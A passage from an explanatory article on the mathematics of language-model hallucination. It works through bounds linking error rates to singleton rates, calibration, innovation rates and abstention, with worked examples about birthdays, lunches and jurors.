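The bound applies to each type of fact separately, so one model can have a high minimum error rate for some types and a low one for others. Kalai and Vempala contrast daily events with the titles of publications. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on their CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. Apart from very recent publications, few titles should appear only once, so the missing mass should be small and the bound close to zero.

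Yet models have become notorious for inventing references. In one case, lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited non-existent legal cases. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but missing mass can't be the main explanation for these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. If so, letting a model look up titles in a database should help, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data, though such a database wouldn't help with questions about lunches.

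A well-calibrated model that rarely invented daily events would count against the theory. The figure of one half is an illustration. Kalai and Vempala didn't measure singleton rates in real training data (experiments that control the rate come later), but they argue that even a corpus covering the whole web could contain many facts that appear only once, such as unremarkable details in the minutes of public meetings.

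They also note that developers work hard to remove duplicates from training text. This makes the singleton rate harder to interpret, since Good–Turing requires independent draws. Removing the repeats from the ten posts would leave six, each about a different person. The singleton rate would rise from 40% to 100%, although the same people would be missing.

### Innovation instead of calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use a simpler quantity to address how far a model can reduce hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data.

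A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contains only true statements. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse is almost always true. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen ones, then a model that innovates at all has a positive hallucination rate with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. Such a model can generate at least one unseen statement. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are, so the chance that this one is true is at most K/|U|. In the lunch example, K/|U| is about one in a million.

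This result establishes only that some hallucination occurs. A second theorem gives the rate. With probability at least 1 − γ,

**hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|))**

For lunches at 99% confidence, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so almost everything new the model generates is false. The formula doesn't include calibration, so even a miscalibrated model can avoid hallucination only by repeating statements from its training data.

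The model that repeats training statements 95% of the time has an innovation rate of 5%, so its hallucination rate is almost exactly 5%. Kalai and Vempala's bound gives nearly the same answer, since a missing mass of 40% minus a miscalibration of 35 points is 5%. The two bounds differ more for a model that devotes the right share of its output, 40%, to unseen statements but repeats some training statements far too often, which gives it a miscalibration of 30 points. Kalai and Vempala's bound then falls to about 10%, while the innovation bound stays at about 40%.

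### Why the earlier bound fails for large corpora

Das and Srivastava assume regular facts but not regular probabilities. Kalai and Vempala have a bound for this case too, but its sparsity term grows with the number of training documents. In Das and Srivastava's notation, with the missing mass itself in place of its estimate, it is

**hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − K(n + 1)/(γ|U|)**

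The factor n comes from step 2 of the proof. Without regular probabilities, one unseen fact might be very common in the source. If the model gives this fact the same low probability as each of a thousand training statements, averaging divides the fact's frequency among all 1,001 members of the group, and nearly all of it goes to the training statements. The more training statements there are, the larger this loss could be.

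For lunches, at 99% confidence, the last term reaches 100% at about 10,000 documents. Beyond a million documents, the bound is empty at any level of confidence. For birthdays, with 364 false dates for each true one, a few hundred documents are enough to make it empty. An empty bound leaves open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination, but doesn't show that it would.

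The innovation bound avoids the problem because it skips step 2. It starts from the probability that the model gives to unseen statements, rather than inferring that probability from the source by averaging, so the bound doesn't depend on n. A larger corpus can still help by reducing the missing mass, so that a calibrated model tends to produce fewer new statements, but it doesn't make those statements any more reliable.

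Das and Srivastava also convert their result back into a bound based on missing mass. A group that contains an unseen statement can contain at most K seen ones, so averaging always leaves the unseen part with at least 1/(K + 1) of its probability. This gives

**hallucination rate ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − 1/(γ|U|) − miscalibration**

This bound does not depend on n, but dividing by K + 1 makes it very weak. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 40% guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 0.00004%, and even a slight miscalibration cancels that guarantee. Das and Srivastava say the result qualitatively recovers the earlier conclusion. The innovation bound is much more useful, and a developer with access to the training data can estimate the innovation rate by sampling the model's output and checking which statements are new.

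One test of this used simple programs that choose each word based on the previous one to six words. The programs were trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They produced new texts about as often as they produced texts that judges (one human and four language models) did not accept as reviews. This only weakly supports the theory, because a text can pass as a review even if nothing in it is true.

### When some unseen statements are more plausible

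Both sets of theorems assume regular facts, which excludes lucky guesses. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption also makes scientific discovery practically impossible. A discovery is a true statement that isn't in the training data, and step 3 of the proof leaves almost no probability for such statements. But a chemist can often tell that one untested compound is more promising than another.

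Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of plausible statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The other unseen statements remain regular. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each frontier statement has a 10% to 20% chance of being true, a model produces on average between four and nine false statements for every discovery.

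The singleton rate then limits discoveries as well as errors. For a calibrated model and a large corpus, the expected probability of generating a discovery is at most about β times the singleton rate. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and genomics data with different singleton rates, and higher rates consistently led to more discoveries. Birthdays have no such frontier because no date is more plausible than another.

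## What changes when the model is asked questions and may say "I don't know"?

Unlike the program in Kalai and Vempala's model, a chatbot answers questions and can abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining still doesn't teach a base model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. Even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of people saying "I don't know", a calibrated model gets at least about as many questions wrong as the singleton rate predicts. The proof starts from the seemingly easier task of judging whether a proposed answer is valid.

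### Using a language model as a classifier

In is-it-valid classification, a program is given a question with a candidate response and labels the response valid or an error. Half of the test examples come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half pair a question with a random wrong answer. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of examples the program labels incorrectly. Labeling by coin toss gives a rate of 50%.

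Any language model can do this task without further training. You compare the probability that the model gives to the response with a threshold of 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. You label the response "valid" if its probability is above the threshold and "error" otherwise. If the number of wrong answers varies between questions, the threshold uses the smallest number.

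Theorem 2 in the *Nature* article relates the model's errors as a classifier to its errors when it answers questions. For any model, and any training distribution without errors,

**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ**

The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap defined earlier. It is the difference between the model's output and the source in the share of responses above the threshold. Theorem 1 is the special case without prompts. (The 2025 preprint numbers these results differently. Its Corollary 1 and Theorems 1, 2 and 3 are Theorems 1, 2, 3 and 4 in *Nature*.)

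The factor of 2 appears because only half of the test examples come from the source. It can't be much larger, because a classifier is wrong about half the time on facts without a pattern, and twice that is already 100%.

Kalai and colleagues raise the objection that a model that always says "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer but is a poor classifier. The theorem allows for this through δ, as the table shows. Suppose the source abstains on 30% of birthday questions, regardless of the person, and the missing mass is 20% of all examples, including abstentions.

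| Model | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the source exactly | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always abstains | 70% | 70 points | none | 0% |
| Has memorised the training data, abstains on everyone else | 20% | 20 points | none | 0% |
| Has memorised the training data, spreads its guesses about everyone else evenly over all dates | 20% | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
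| Has memorised the training data, guesses one favourite date for each other person | 20% | 20 points | none | 19.9% |

The two guessing models also abstain 30% of the time, as the source does. They err equally often, but the theorem gives a minimum error rate only for the one that spreads its guesses. The model with favourite dates is overconfident, and its large δ cancels the bound. A model can therefore err often even when the theorem gives no minimum for it.

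*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks the version of the theorem without prompts against the first two models and another that picks every valid statement with equal probability. This last model makes no errors and has a δ of zero, even though its probabilities don't reflect how common each statement is. But it requires a complete list of valid statements, including those missing from the training data.

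### The proof above and below the threshold

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. The threshold is 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Let k be the largest number of valid responses to any question.

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are wrong answers that it labels valid. Take one such answer to a question that comes up with probability μ. The test picks it from at least K wrong answers, in half of the examples, so it adds at most μ/(2K) to the misclassification rate. The model gives this answer more than 1/K of the time when someone asks the question, so it adds at least μ/K to the error rate. That is at least twice as much.
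2. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid responses that it labels as errors. Suppose these make up 20% of the source. They then add 10 points to the misclassification rate. If δ is zero, the model must also give responses below the threshold 20% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because each question has at most k valid responses and each of them has a probability of at most 1/K. For birthdays, valid responses can account for at most 2/364, or 0.55%, of the output. The remaining 19.45% must be errors.

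If δ isn't zero, the model may produce up to δ fewer responses below the threshold, so the minimum falls by δ. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Most of the bound's looseness comes from step 1. If a model gives the same wrong date 70% of the time, that date adds 0.7μ to the error rate, but the proof counts only about μ/364 of it. The proof needs to subtract δ only when a model gives too many responses above the threshold, because that model could be replacing guesses with abstentions. A model that gives too few has even more of its output below the threshold, where nearly everything is wrong, so the bound holds without subtracting δ.

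### Why pretraining should make the gap small

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of log(1/p̂) over the training text, where p̂ is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text. Let T be the set of responses above the threshold. The model gives T a total probability of p̂(T), and its share of the source is p(T). Now multiply the probability of everything in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. Without prompts, the loss changes by

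log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T)) − p(T) × log s

The first term comes from the rescaling, which affects every response, and the second is the direct effect on responses in T. At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. Unless δ is zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training hasn't yet reached its minimum.

In the earlier example, responses in T made up 65% of the model's output and 60% of the source. The best s for that model is about 0.81, which lowers T's share of the output to 60% and the loss by 0.008 bits per example. That gain is small compared with the 8.5 bits in a single birthday, so a model has to fit the text closely before a 5-point gap is sure to disappear.

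With prompts, the same s applies to every question, and δ is the gap averaged over all of them. A model can be overconfident about actors' birthdays and underconfident about scientists' and still have a δ of zero, which makes the condition easier to meet than ordinary calibration.

The argument concerns the loss on the whole source, but developers minimise the loss on a finite sample of it, and the difference matters for arbitrary facts. A model that memorised its training data and gave everything else zero probability would have the lowest possible training loss, but its loss on new text would be infinite. Its δ would equal the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and the model's own responses exceed the threshold. The auditor should use text held back from training, because this model would seem to have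 no gap on the examples it memorised.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop the argument in terms of loss on new text. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about its most likely answer if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence in that answer would lower this loss. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions for which its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence on them would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn. The model can make this adjustment only if it can predict its confidence before it writes the first word of its answer.

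They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. After post-training, many models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also made calibration worse on the mathematics problems, where a model usually can't predict its final answer in advance.

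In one comparison of three related models, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The first two were trained only with the kind of loss used in pretraining, which preference training doesn't use. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reproduces a similar result from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

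These experiments support the general claim that pretraining produces calibration, but they don't measure δ. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a model's confidence with how often its most common answer was correct, while δ compares its whole output with the source. The two can differ when a question has many possible answers, because the most common one may have little of the probability.

### The bound for arbitrary facts

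Theorem 2 applies to errors of every kind, including grammar and spelling mistakes, but a classifier can detect these more easily than wrong birthdays. Horokh and Rizzo explain this difference with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The higher the dimension, the more examples a classifier may need. With one proposed birthday for each of 1,000 people, any combination of true and false is possible, so the dimension is at least 1,000, and it grows with every person added. The rules of grammar have a much shorter description and a lower dimension.

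Kalai and colleagues quantify this difficulty for arbitrary facts by adapting the singleton rate, sr, to text with abstentions. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example gives it an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, including abstentions.

Theorem 3 has two parts. Whatever algorithm produces the model, with a probability of at least 99%,

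**err ≥ sr − 2 / min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ**

There is also an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model (δ = 0) for which, with a probability of at least 99%,

**err ≤ sr − sr / (max |E_c| + 1) + 13 / √N**

The probability covers the random draw of the correct answers as well as the choice of training examples. For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a million training examples and perfect calibration, the lower bound is 20 − 0.55 − 11.8, or about 7.7%. The upper bound is 20 − 0.05 + 1.3, or about 21.2%. With more examples, the two bounds move closer together:

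| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 1 trillion | 19.4% | 19.9% |

With a billion examples, the best possible calibrated model gets between about 19% and 20% of questions wrong. Each point of miscalibration (δ) lowers the first column by one point, so with a δ of 5 points the minimum for a billion examples would be 13.9%. The theorem sets no maximum error rate for models in general, and many calibrated models could do much worse.

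### Drawing the answer after training

The proof of the lower bound must show that the classifier does badly on questions the training data doesn't answer. This is difficult because the theorem covers every possible algorithm, so the proof can't assume anything about how the model assigns probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues solve this by treating answers missing from the training data as if they were drawn after training. In the arbitrary-facts model, each correct answer is an independent random draw, so if nothing in the training data answers the question about Farid's birthday, the trained model doesn't depend on the date. The chances are therefore the same if the date is drawn after training, when the model's probabilities and the classifier's labels are already fixed.

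Suppose the classifier has labelled 73 of the 365 dates as valid for Farid. There is an 80% chance that the date drawn is one of the other 292, in which case the classifier rejects the correct answer. It also accepts 20% of the wrong answers on average. The test contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the misclassification rate is the average of 80% and 20%, which is 50%. If the classifier labels no dates as valid, the two figures are 100% and 0%, and if it labels them all as valid, they are 0% and 100%. The average is 50% however the dates are labelled, so no algorithm can do better than a coin toss.

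If the missing mass is 20%, the misclassification rate is therefore at least about half of that, or 10%. Theorem 2 doubles this rate and subtracts the other terms, which gives a minimum error rate of just under 20%. The proof then uses the Good–Turing estimate to replace the missing mass with the singleton rate. The only new complication is abstention, which the proof handles by treating every "I don't know" in the training data as a repetition of the same item. This can change the number of singletons by at most one.

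The 50% is an average over the possible dates, and a classifier could be lucky. But luck evens out over many independent questions, provided that no single question counts for much of the total. A question that came up often would probably have an answer in the training data, so with a million examples, the proof can assume that no unanswered question accounts for more than about one in 50,000 of the source's examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average, then bounds the effect of luck.

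Independence between facts makes this bound much more useful for birthdays than Kalai and Vempala's. Their proof had to cover worlds in which the truth of one statement depends on others, so many guesses could be right together. At 99% confidence, their bound therefore subtracted 82 percentage points for lucky guesses, which made it uninformative. The corresponding deduction here is 0.55 points at any confidence level.

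But the deduction for sampling error is larger, at 11.8 points for a million examples compared with 0.6 before. Much of this comes from rounding that keeps the formula short. The more exact expressions in the supplement's proof reduce the deduction to 2.7 points, which raises the minimum error rate from 7.7% to 16.7%.

### Memorising or guessing

The upper bound comes from an algorithm that builds the model described earlier under calibration, which memorises the answers in its training data and otherwise abstains or guesses. It assigns these probabilities, where α_c is the probability that the source answers question c:

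| Response | If the training data answers the question | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | α_c | α_c / 365 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | α_c / 365 |
| "I don't know" | 1 − α_c | 1 − α_c |

This model errs only on questions whose answers are not in the training data. Its error rate is the missing mass times 364/365, because one guess in 365 is right by chance. The missing mass is close to the singleton rate, so the error rate is too.

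The model's δ is exactly zero at any threshold. On questions that the training data answers, its probabilities match the source's. On the others, it abstains with the same probability as the source and gives all 365 dates equal probability, so the dates are either all above the threshold or all below it. Their total probability is α_c, as in the source. The model can't identify the correct date, but this doesn't affect δ, which depends only on the total.

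The algorithm needs to know α_c even for questions it has never seen. The arbitrary-facts model allows this, because only the correct answers are random. A real model would have to learn from similar questions how often people answer a new one.

Abstentions in the training text don't prevent hallucination, because whether someone in the source answers a question about Farid's birthday depends on what that person knows, not on whether the answer reached the training data. A calibrated model reproduces the source's abstention rate. If the source abstains 30% of the time, the model abstains on 30% of questions about people whose birthdays appear in the training data and 30% of questions about people whose birthdays don't. With a missing mass of 20%, the second group accounts for about 29% of all questions. The model abstains on about 9% of all questions within this group and gives wrong dates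 on the other 20%.

To avoid the errors, the model would have to abstain on the whole group. It would then be the third model in the first table, with no errors and a δ of 20 points. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues describes such a system, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the preprint therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

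Das and Srivastava showed that, in the setting without prompts, a model that gives up calibration avoids hallucination only if it generates nothing new. But a model that can say "I don't know" has a valid response even to a question it has never seen. Post-training could teach it to give that response, though scoring rules that reward guessing discourage abstaining, as a later section explains.

### Questions with only a few options

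The deduction of 2/|E_c| is small for birthdays but grows quickly as the number of candidates falls. For someone's month of birth, there are 11 wrong answers, so the deduction is 18.2 percentage points. With a singleton rate of 20%, Theorem 3's lower bound on the error rate is then at most 1.8%, however large the training set, although the memorise-or-guess model would err on about 18.3% of questions. For a question with two options, such as which twin was born first, the deduction is 200 percentage points, so the bound is always negative and rules out no error rate.

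This happens because the threshold equals 1 when there is only one wrong answer, and no response can have a probability above 1. The classifier therefore labels every response as an error, even one that the model gives with complete certainty. Its misclassification rate is 50% for every model, so the rate provides no information about the model's errors.

Kalai and colleagues have a separate result, Theorem 4, for multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid response, which rules out abstention. If every question has at least C options, then

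**err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)**

G is the set of classifiers you can make from a given type of language model by choosing its parameters and a threshold, and opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate among them. The formula contains no δ, so it holds for uncalibrated models too.

The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1 instead of fixing it. A response to which the model assigns a probability of 0.7 exceeds the threshold 70% of the time. Suppose a model picks the correct option 70% of the time on questions with four options. The classifier rejects the correct option 30% of the time, which is the model's error rate. The three wrong options have a combined probability of 30%, so the classifier accepts each of them 10% of the time on average. Its misclassification rate is the average of 30% and 10%, or 20%. The formula 2 × (1 − 1/4) × 20% gives the model's error rate of 30%.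 Since 20% is an average over all thresholds, at least one threshold has a misclassification rate of 20% or less, so opt(G) is at most 20%.

The theorem is most useful for patterns that a type of model can't represent. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with trigram models, which must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it gives each ending the same probability after both prompts. No threshold can separate the right endings from the wrong ones, and opt(G) is 1/2. With two options, the minimum error rate is also 1/2 if both prompts are equally common.

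For arbitrary facts, opt(G) may be zero, because a large enough model could in principle store every answer, including those missing from its training data. The random threshold still gives a lower bound on the error rate of the model that training produces. On a question that the training data doesn't answer, every threshold misclassifies half of the test examples on average, again because the answer can be treated as drawn after training. If 20% of true-or-false questions are of this kind, the average misclassification rate is at least 10%, and so is the model's expected error rate. A model that guesses at random on those questions and answers the rest correctly has an expected error rate of exactly 10%.

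## What do the definitions assume, and which assumptions matter?

The bound for arbitrary facts, Theorem 3, rests on seven assumptions about questions, answers and training text. Real questions can violate all of them, with different effects on the minimum error rate:

| Assumption | Example of a violation | Effect on the minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each question has one correct answer | "Name one of the jurors" | Falls for blind guesses, but a calibrated model may err even on questions it has seen |
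| Answers to different questions are independent | A first name hints at a birth decade | Falls, sometimes to zero |
| Each fact has one wording | "3 July" and "07/03" | Probably rises |
| The training text has no errors | A misprinted date | Probably rises |
| Training and use involve the same questions | Users ask about more obscure people | Rises or falls |
| The plausible responses form a finite set | The possible meanings of an acronym | Hardly changes, if gibberish doesn't count as plausible |
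| Every response is clearly valid or clearly wrong | A date that is one day off | Depends on where the grader draws the line |

### Questions with several correct answers

Suppose a court summons 50 people and picks 12 at random as a jury. The question "Name one of the jurors" has 12 valid answers and 38 wrong ones, so a model guessing blindly is wrong 76% of the time. In general, a blind guess among M candidates, k of them valid, is wrong with probability 1 − k/M.

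A model also needs less information to answer a question that has more valid answers. There are about 121 billion ways to pick 12 jurors from 50 people, so the full list of jurors has an entropy of 36.8 bits. But a model that has read the name of one randomly chosen juror can name a juror correctly every time, and that name carries only log2(50/12), or 2.06 bits, of information about the list. To name the foreman, who could be any of the 50, the model needs log2(50), or 5.64 bits.

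Theorem 3 doesn't cover such questions. Theorem 2 does, but it lowers the minimum error rate by the ratio of valid to wrong responses, which is 12/38, or 0.32. (If "I don't know" also counts as valid, the ratio is 13/38, or 0.34.) A model with no information gives each name a probability of 2%, which is below the threshold of 1/38. The classifier therefore rejects every name and has a misclassification rate of 50%, while δ is zero. The minimum error rate is 2 × 50% − 32%, or 68%, and the actual rate is 76%. With 25 valid answers out of 50, the ratio is 1 and the minimum falls to zero, although a blind guess is still wrong half the time.

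When a question has several correct answers, calibration can cause a model to make errors even if the training text contains one of those answers. Suppose the source names all 12 jurors equally often, and the training text includes just one of those mentions. A model that reproduces the source's frequencies gives the known name in only 1/12 of its replies. It spreads the other 11/12 over the remaining 49 people, 38 of whom were not on the jury, so it is wrong 71% of the time. It could avoid every error by repeating the one name it knows, but its δ would then be 11/12. With several correct answers, the missing mass has to count pairs of questions and answers, so even a question that appears in the training text can contribute to it.

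Pretraining favours the model that spreads its replies, because the other 11 names will turn up in new text. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) examines this problem for training on example answers, where any correct answer is acceptable. It shows that methods that maximise likelihood can fail, and offers a method that learns to answer nearly as well as the person who wrote the examples. The number of examples this method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules about which answers are correct. This helps greatly when the rules are simple, but much less for juries, because each new trial adds 36.8 bits to that logarithm, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of trials.

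Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove that seeing one correct answer per question can be much less useful than seeing all of them. In one of their examples, the task is to name one transport connection for a village. Either every village in the region has a bus plus a train or a boat, with no pattern to which, or no village has a bus and all have both a train and a boat. The full timetable for one village shows which case holds, and then "bus" or "train" is a correct answer everywhere. But if travellers report one connection each and never mention buses, no number of reports about other villages will show which case holds. For a new village, "bus" is wrong if the region has no buses, and "train" is wrong half the time if it does.

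Even when it is possible to learn from examples that each give only one correct answer, it can take far more data than learning from examples that list every correct answer. If each question has at most two correct answers, cutting the error rate to a tenth can take about 100 times as many single-answer examples in the worst case, compared with about 10 times as many examples with complete lists.

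### Ignorance and variety

A model that has learned all 12 jurors' names and gives each equally often has an output entropy of log2(12), or 3.58 bits, and an error rate of zero. The entropy would be the same if the model named 12 non-jurors equally often, but every answer would be wrong. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the standard distinction between two causes of varied answers: epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task itself, for example because several answers or phrasings are equally good.

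Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, split output entropy into these two parts. They first treat all the correct answers as a single outcome and calculate the entropy over that outcome and each of the wrong answers. This is the epistemic entropy. The aleatoric entropy is the entropy among the correct answers alone, and it counts only as often as the model is correct:

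**output entropy = epistemic entropy + P(correct) × aleatoric entropy**

For the jury question, this gives:

| Model | Output entropy (bits) | From ignorance | From variety | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names all 12 jurors equally often | 3.58 | 0 | 3.58 | 0% |
| Always names the same juror | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Has seen one juror's name and matches the source's frequencies | 5.56 | 4.60 | 0.96 | 71% |
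| Has no information and spreads its guesses evenly | 5.64 | 4.78 | 0.86 | 76% |
| Names 12 non-jurors equally often | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0 | 100% |
| Always names the same non-juror | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness of epistemic entropy. It reflects how widely a model spreads its wrong answers, so a model that always makes the same mistake scores zero. Calculating it also requires knowing which answers are correct, so it can explain a model's errors but can't detect them while the model is in use.

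Liu and colleagues applied the split to GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL by showing each model a picture with two true and two false descriptions and asking for a true one. They compared the entropies from a single prompt with those from an average over prompts that differed in ways such as phrasing or the order of options. A single prompt tended to make the epistemic entropy too low, and so to overstate the model's knowledge, especially when the model was less confident.

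### When one fact hints at another

The arbitrary-facts model assumes that training on other people's birth years can't help with Mildred's, but a language model can learn from other Mildreds that the name was once fashionable, which is a clue to when she was born.

Suppose birth years are spread evenly over 80 years, which gives an answer entropy of 6.32 bits. Suppose also that half of all people named Mildred were born in one decade, and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven. The answer entropy for a Mildred is then 5.73 bits, so knowing the name lowers it by only about 0.6 bits. But a guess from the most common decade for Mildreds is correct once in 20 times instead of once in 80, which lowers the error rate from 98.75% to 95%. If the question asks only for the decade, knowing the name lowers the error rate from 87.5% to 50%.

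Fano's inequality can account for such hints. You can subtract the 0.6 bits from the answer entropy, as Zhao and colleagues do when they let the answer probabilities depend on the prompt, or you can count them as information that the model has. Doing both would make the bound needlessly weak. However, the claim that a model has no information about a fact absent from its training data no longer holds.

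Dependence is a bigger problem for Theorem 3, because the proof treats each missing answer as if it were drawn after training. Suppose the training text lists many pairs of twins and gives the birthday of only one twin in each pair, once. Each of these birthdays is a singleton, so the singleton rate is high. But the missing birthdays are not arbitrary facts, because a model can work out each one without error from the other twin's birthday.

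Das and Srivastava measure the effect of such hints in their model without prompts. If no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one, then on average

**hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − rK/|U|)**

Here K is still the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. For birth years, K/|U| is about 1/80. A year in the fashionable decade is four times as likely as average, so r = 4 and the factor in brackets is 95%, which matches the error rate for Mildred. A guarantee at 99% confidence requires multiplying rK/|U| by 100, which makes the bound for birth years empty. For lunches, K/|U| is one in a million, so at the same confidence level the factor is still 99% with r = 100, and the bound doesn't become empty until r reaches 10,000.

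Patterns lower the minimum error rate, but they may also encourage guessing. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compares 15 relations using questions for which the models had no evidence. A relation links a subject to an answer, such as a person to a birthplace. It is highly linear if one fixed transformation turns a model's internal representation of each subject into something close to the representation of its answer. All four models in the main test answered instead of refusing more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A correlation across 15 relations doesn't prove that linearity causes guessing, but it fits the idea that a model is less likely to abstain when it can easily produce a plausible answer.

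### Wording, training text and the choice of questions

Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact has several wordings, though they don't prove it. Extra date formats barely affect the bound. If each date has three formats, there are four valid responses and 1,092 wrong ones, so the deduction in Theorem 2 falls from 0.55 to 0.37 percentage points. It is a bigger problem if the model fails to connect different wordings of the same fact, because it may then learn a birthday that appears twice, in different words, no better than birthdays that appear only once.

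*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if it disappears under an equivalent phrasing of the question, and a "confabulation" if it recurs under every phrasing. An error caused by a missing fact should be a confabulation, since no phrasing can supply the fact. The test is less reliable when there are few possible answers, because a lucky guess can be mistaken for knowledge. With five phrasings and an independent guess each time, a model with no information gets at least one right 97% of the time if there are two options, but only 1.4% of the time if the answer is a birthday.

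Errors in the training text add to those caused by missing facts. Suppose 5% of the dates in the source are wrong, the missing mass is 20%, and the model never abstains. If the model reproduces the source's frequencies, it will err on nearly all of the missing 20% and on 5% of the other 80%, so its error rate is about 24%. Theorem 2 does not apply here because it assumes that the source never produces an error.

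The theorems also assume that users ask each question as often as it comes up in the source of the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be even higher when it fails. But they could also be lower. With a missing mass of 20%, a model that guesses will err about 40% of the time if users ask about the missing people twice as often as they come up in the source, and almost never if users ask only about celebrities. You therefore can't predict a model's test score from the singleton rate of its training text unless the test questions come from a similar source.

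Theorem 2 requires a finite set of plausible responses because the classification test picks wrong answers from it at random. Such a set is easy to specify for birthdays but not for many other questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different expansion, and nobody could list all the others that would have sounded plausible.

The assumption that the wrong answers are plausible matters more. If you add strings such as "37 July" to the candidate set for birthdays until it contains 10,000 wrong answers, the threshold drops to 1/10,000. A model that knows nothing and guesses evenly among the 365 real dates gives each one a probability above the threshold and correctly rejects the gibberish. Its misclassification rate is only 1.8%, so the lower bound on its error rate is about 3.6%, although the model is still wrong 99.7% of the time. Kalai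 and colleagues avoid this by putting nonsense in a separate category, which counts as an error if the model produces it but never appears in the classification test.

Finally, the theorems assume that responses have already been divided into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the theory of classifying pictures as dogs or cats, which doesn't depend on how a picture of both is labelled. The theorems hold for any such division, but the error rate depends on which one is used. For short factual answers, the division is fairly clear. The automatic grader used by Zhao and colleagues disagreed with human judgements on two of 300 answers. The choice matters much more for long responses. If a single falsehood makes a response an error, a response with 50 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, has about a 40% chance of being an error.

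### Generation in the limit

Generation in the limit, a model Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, has no questions, abstentions or probabilities. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements of some kind. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must output a string the adversary hasn't yet revealed. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the chosen language.

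Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. Their proof doesn't cover arbitrary facts about an unlimited number of people. If each person can have any of 365 birthdays, there are too many possible sets of true statements to put in such a list.

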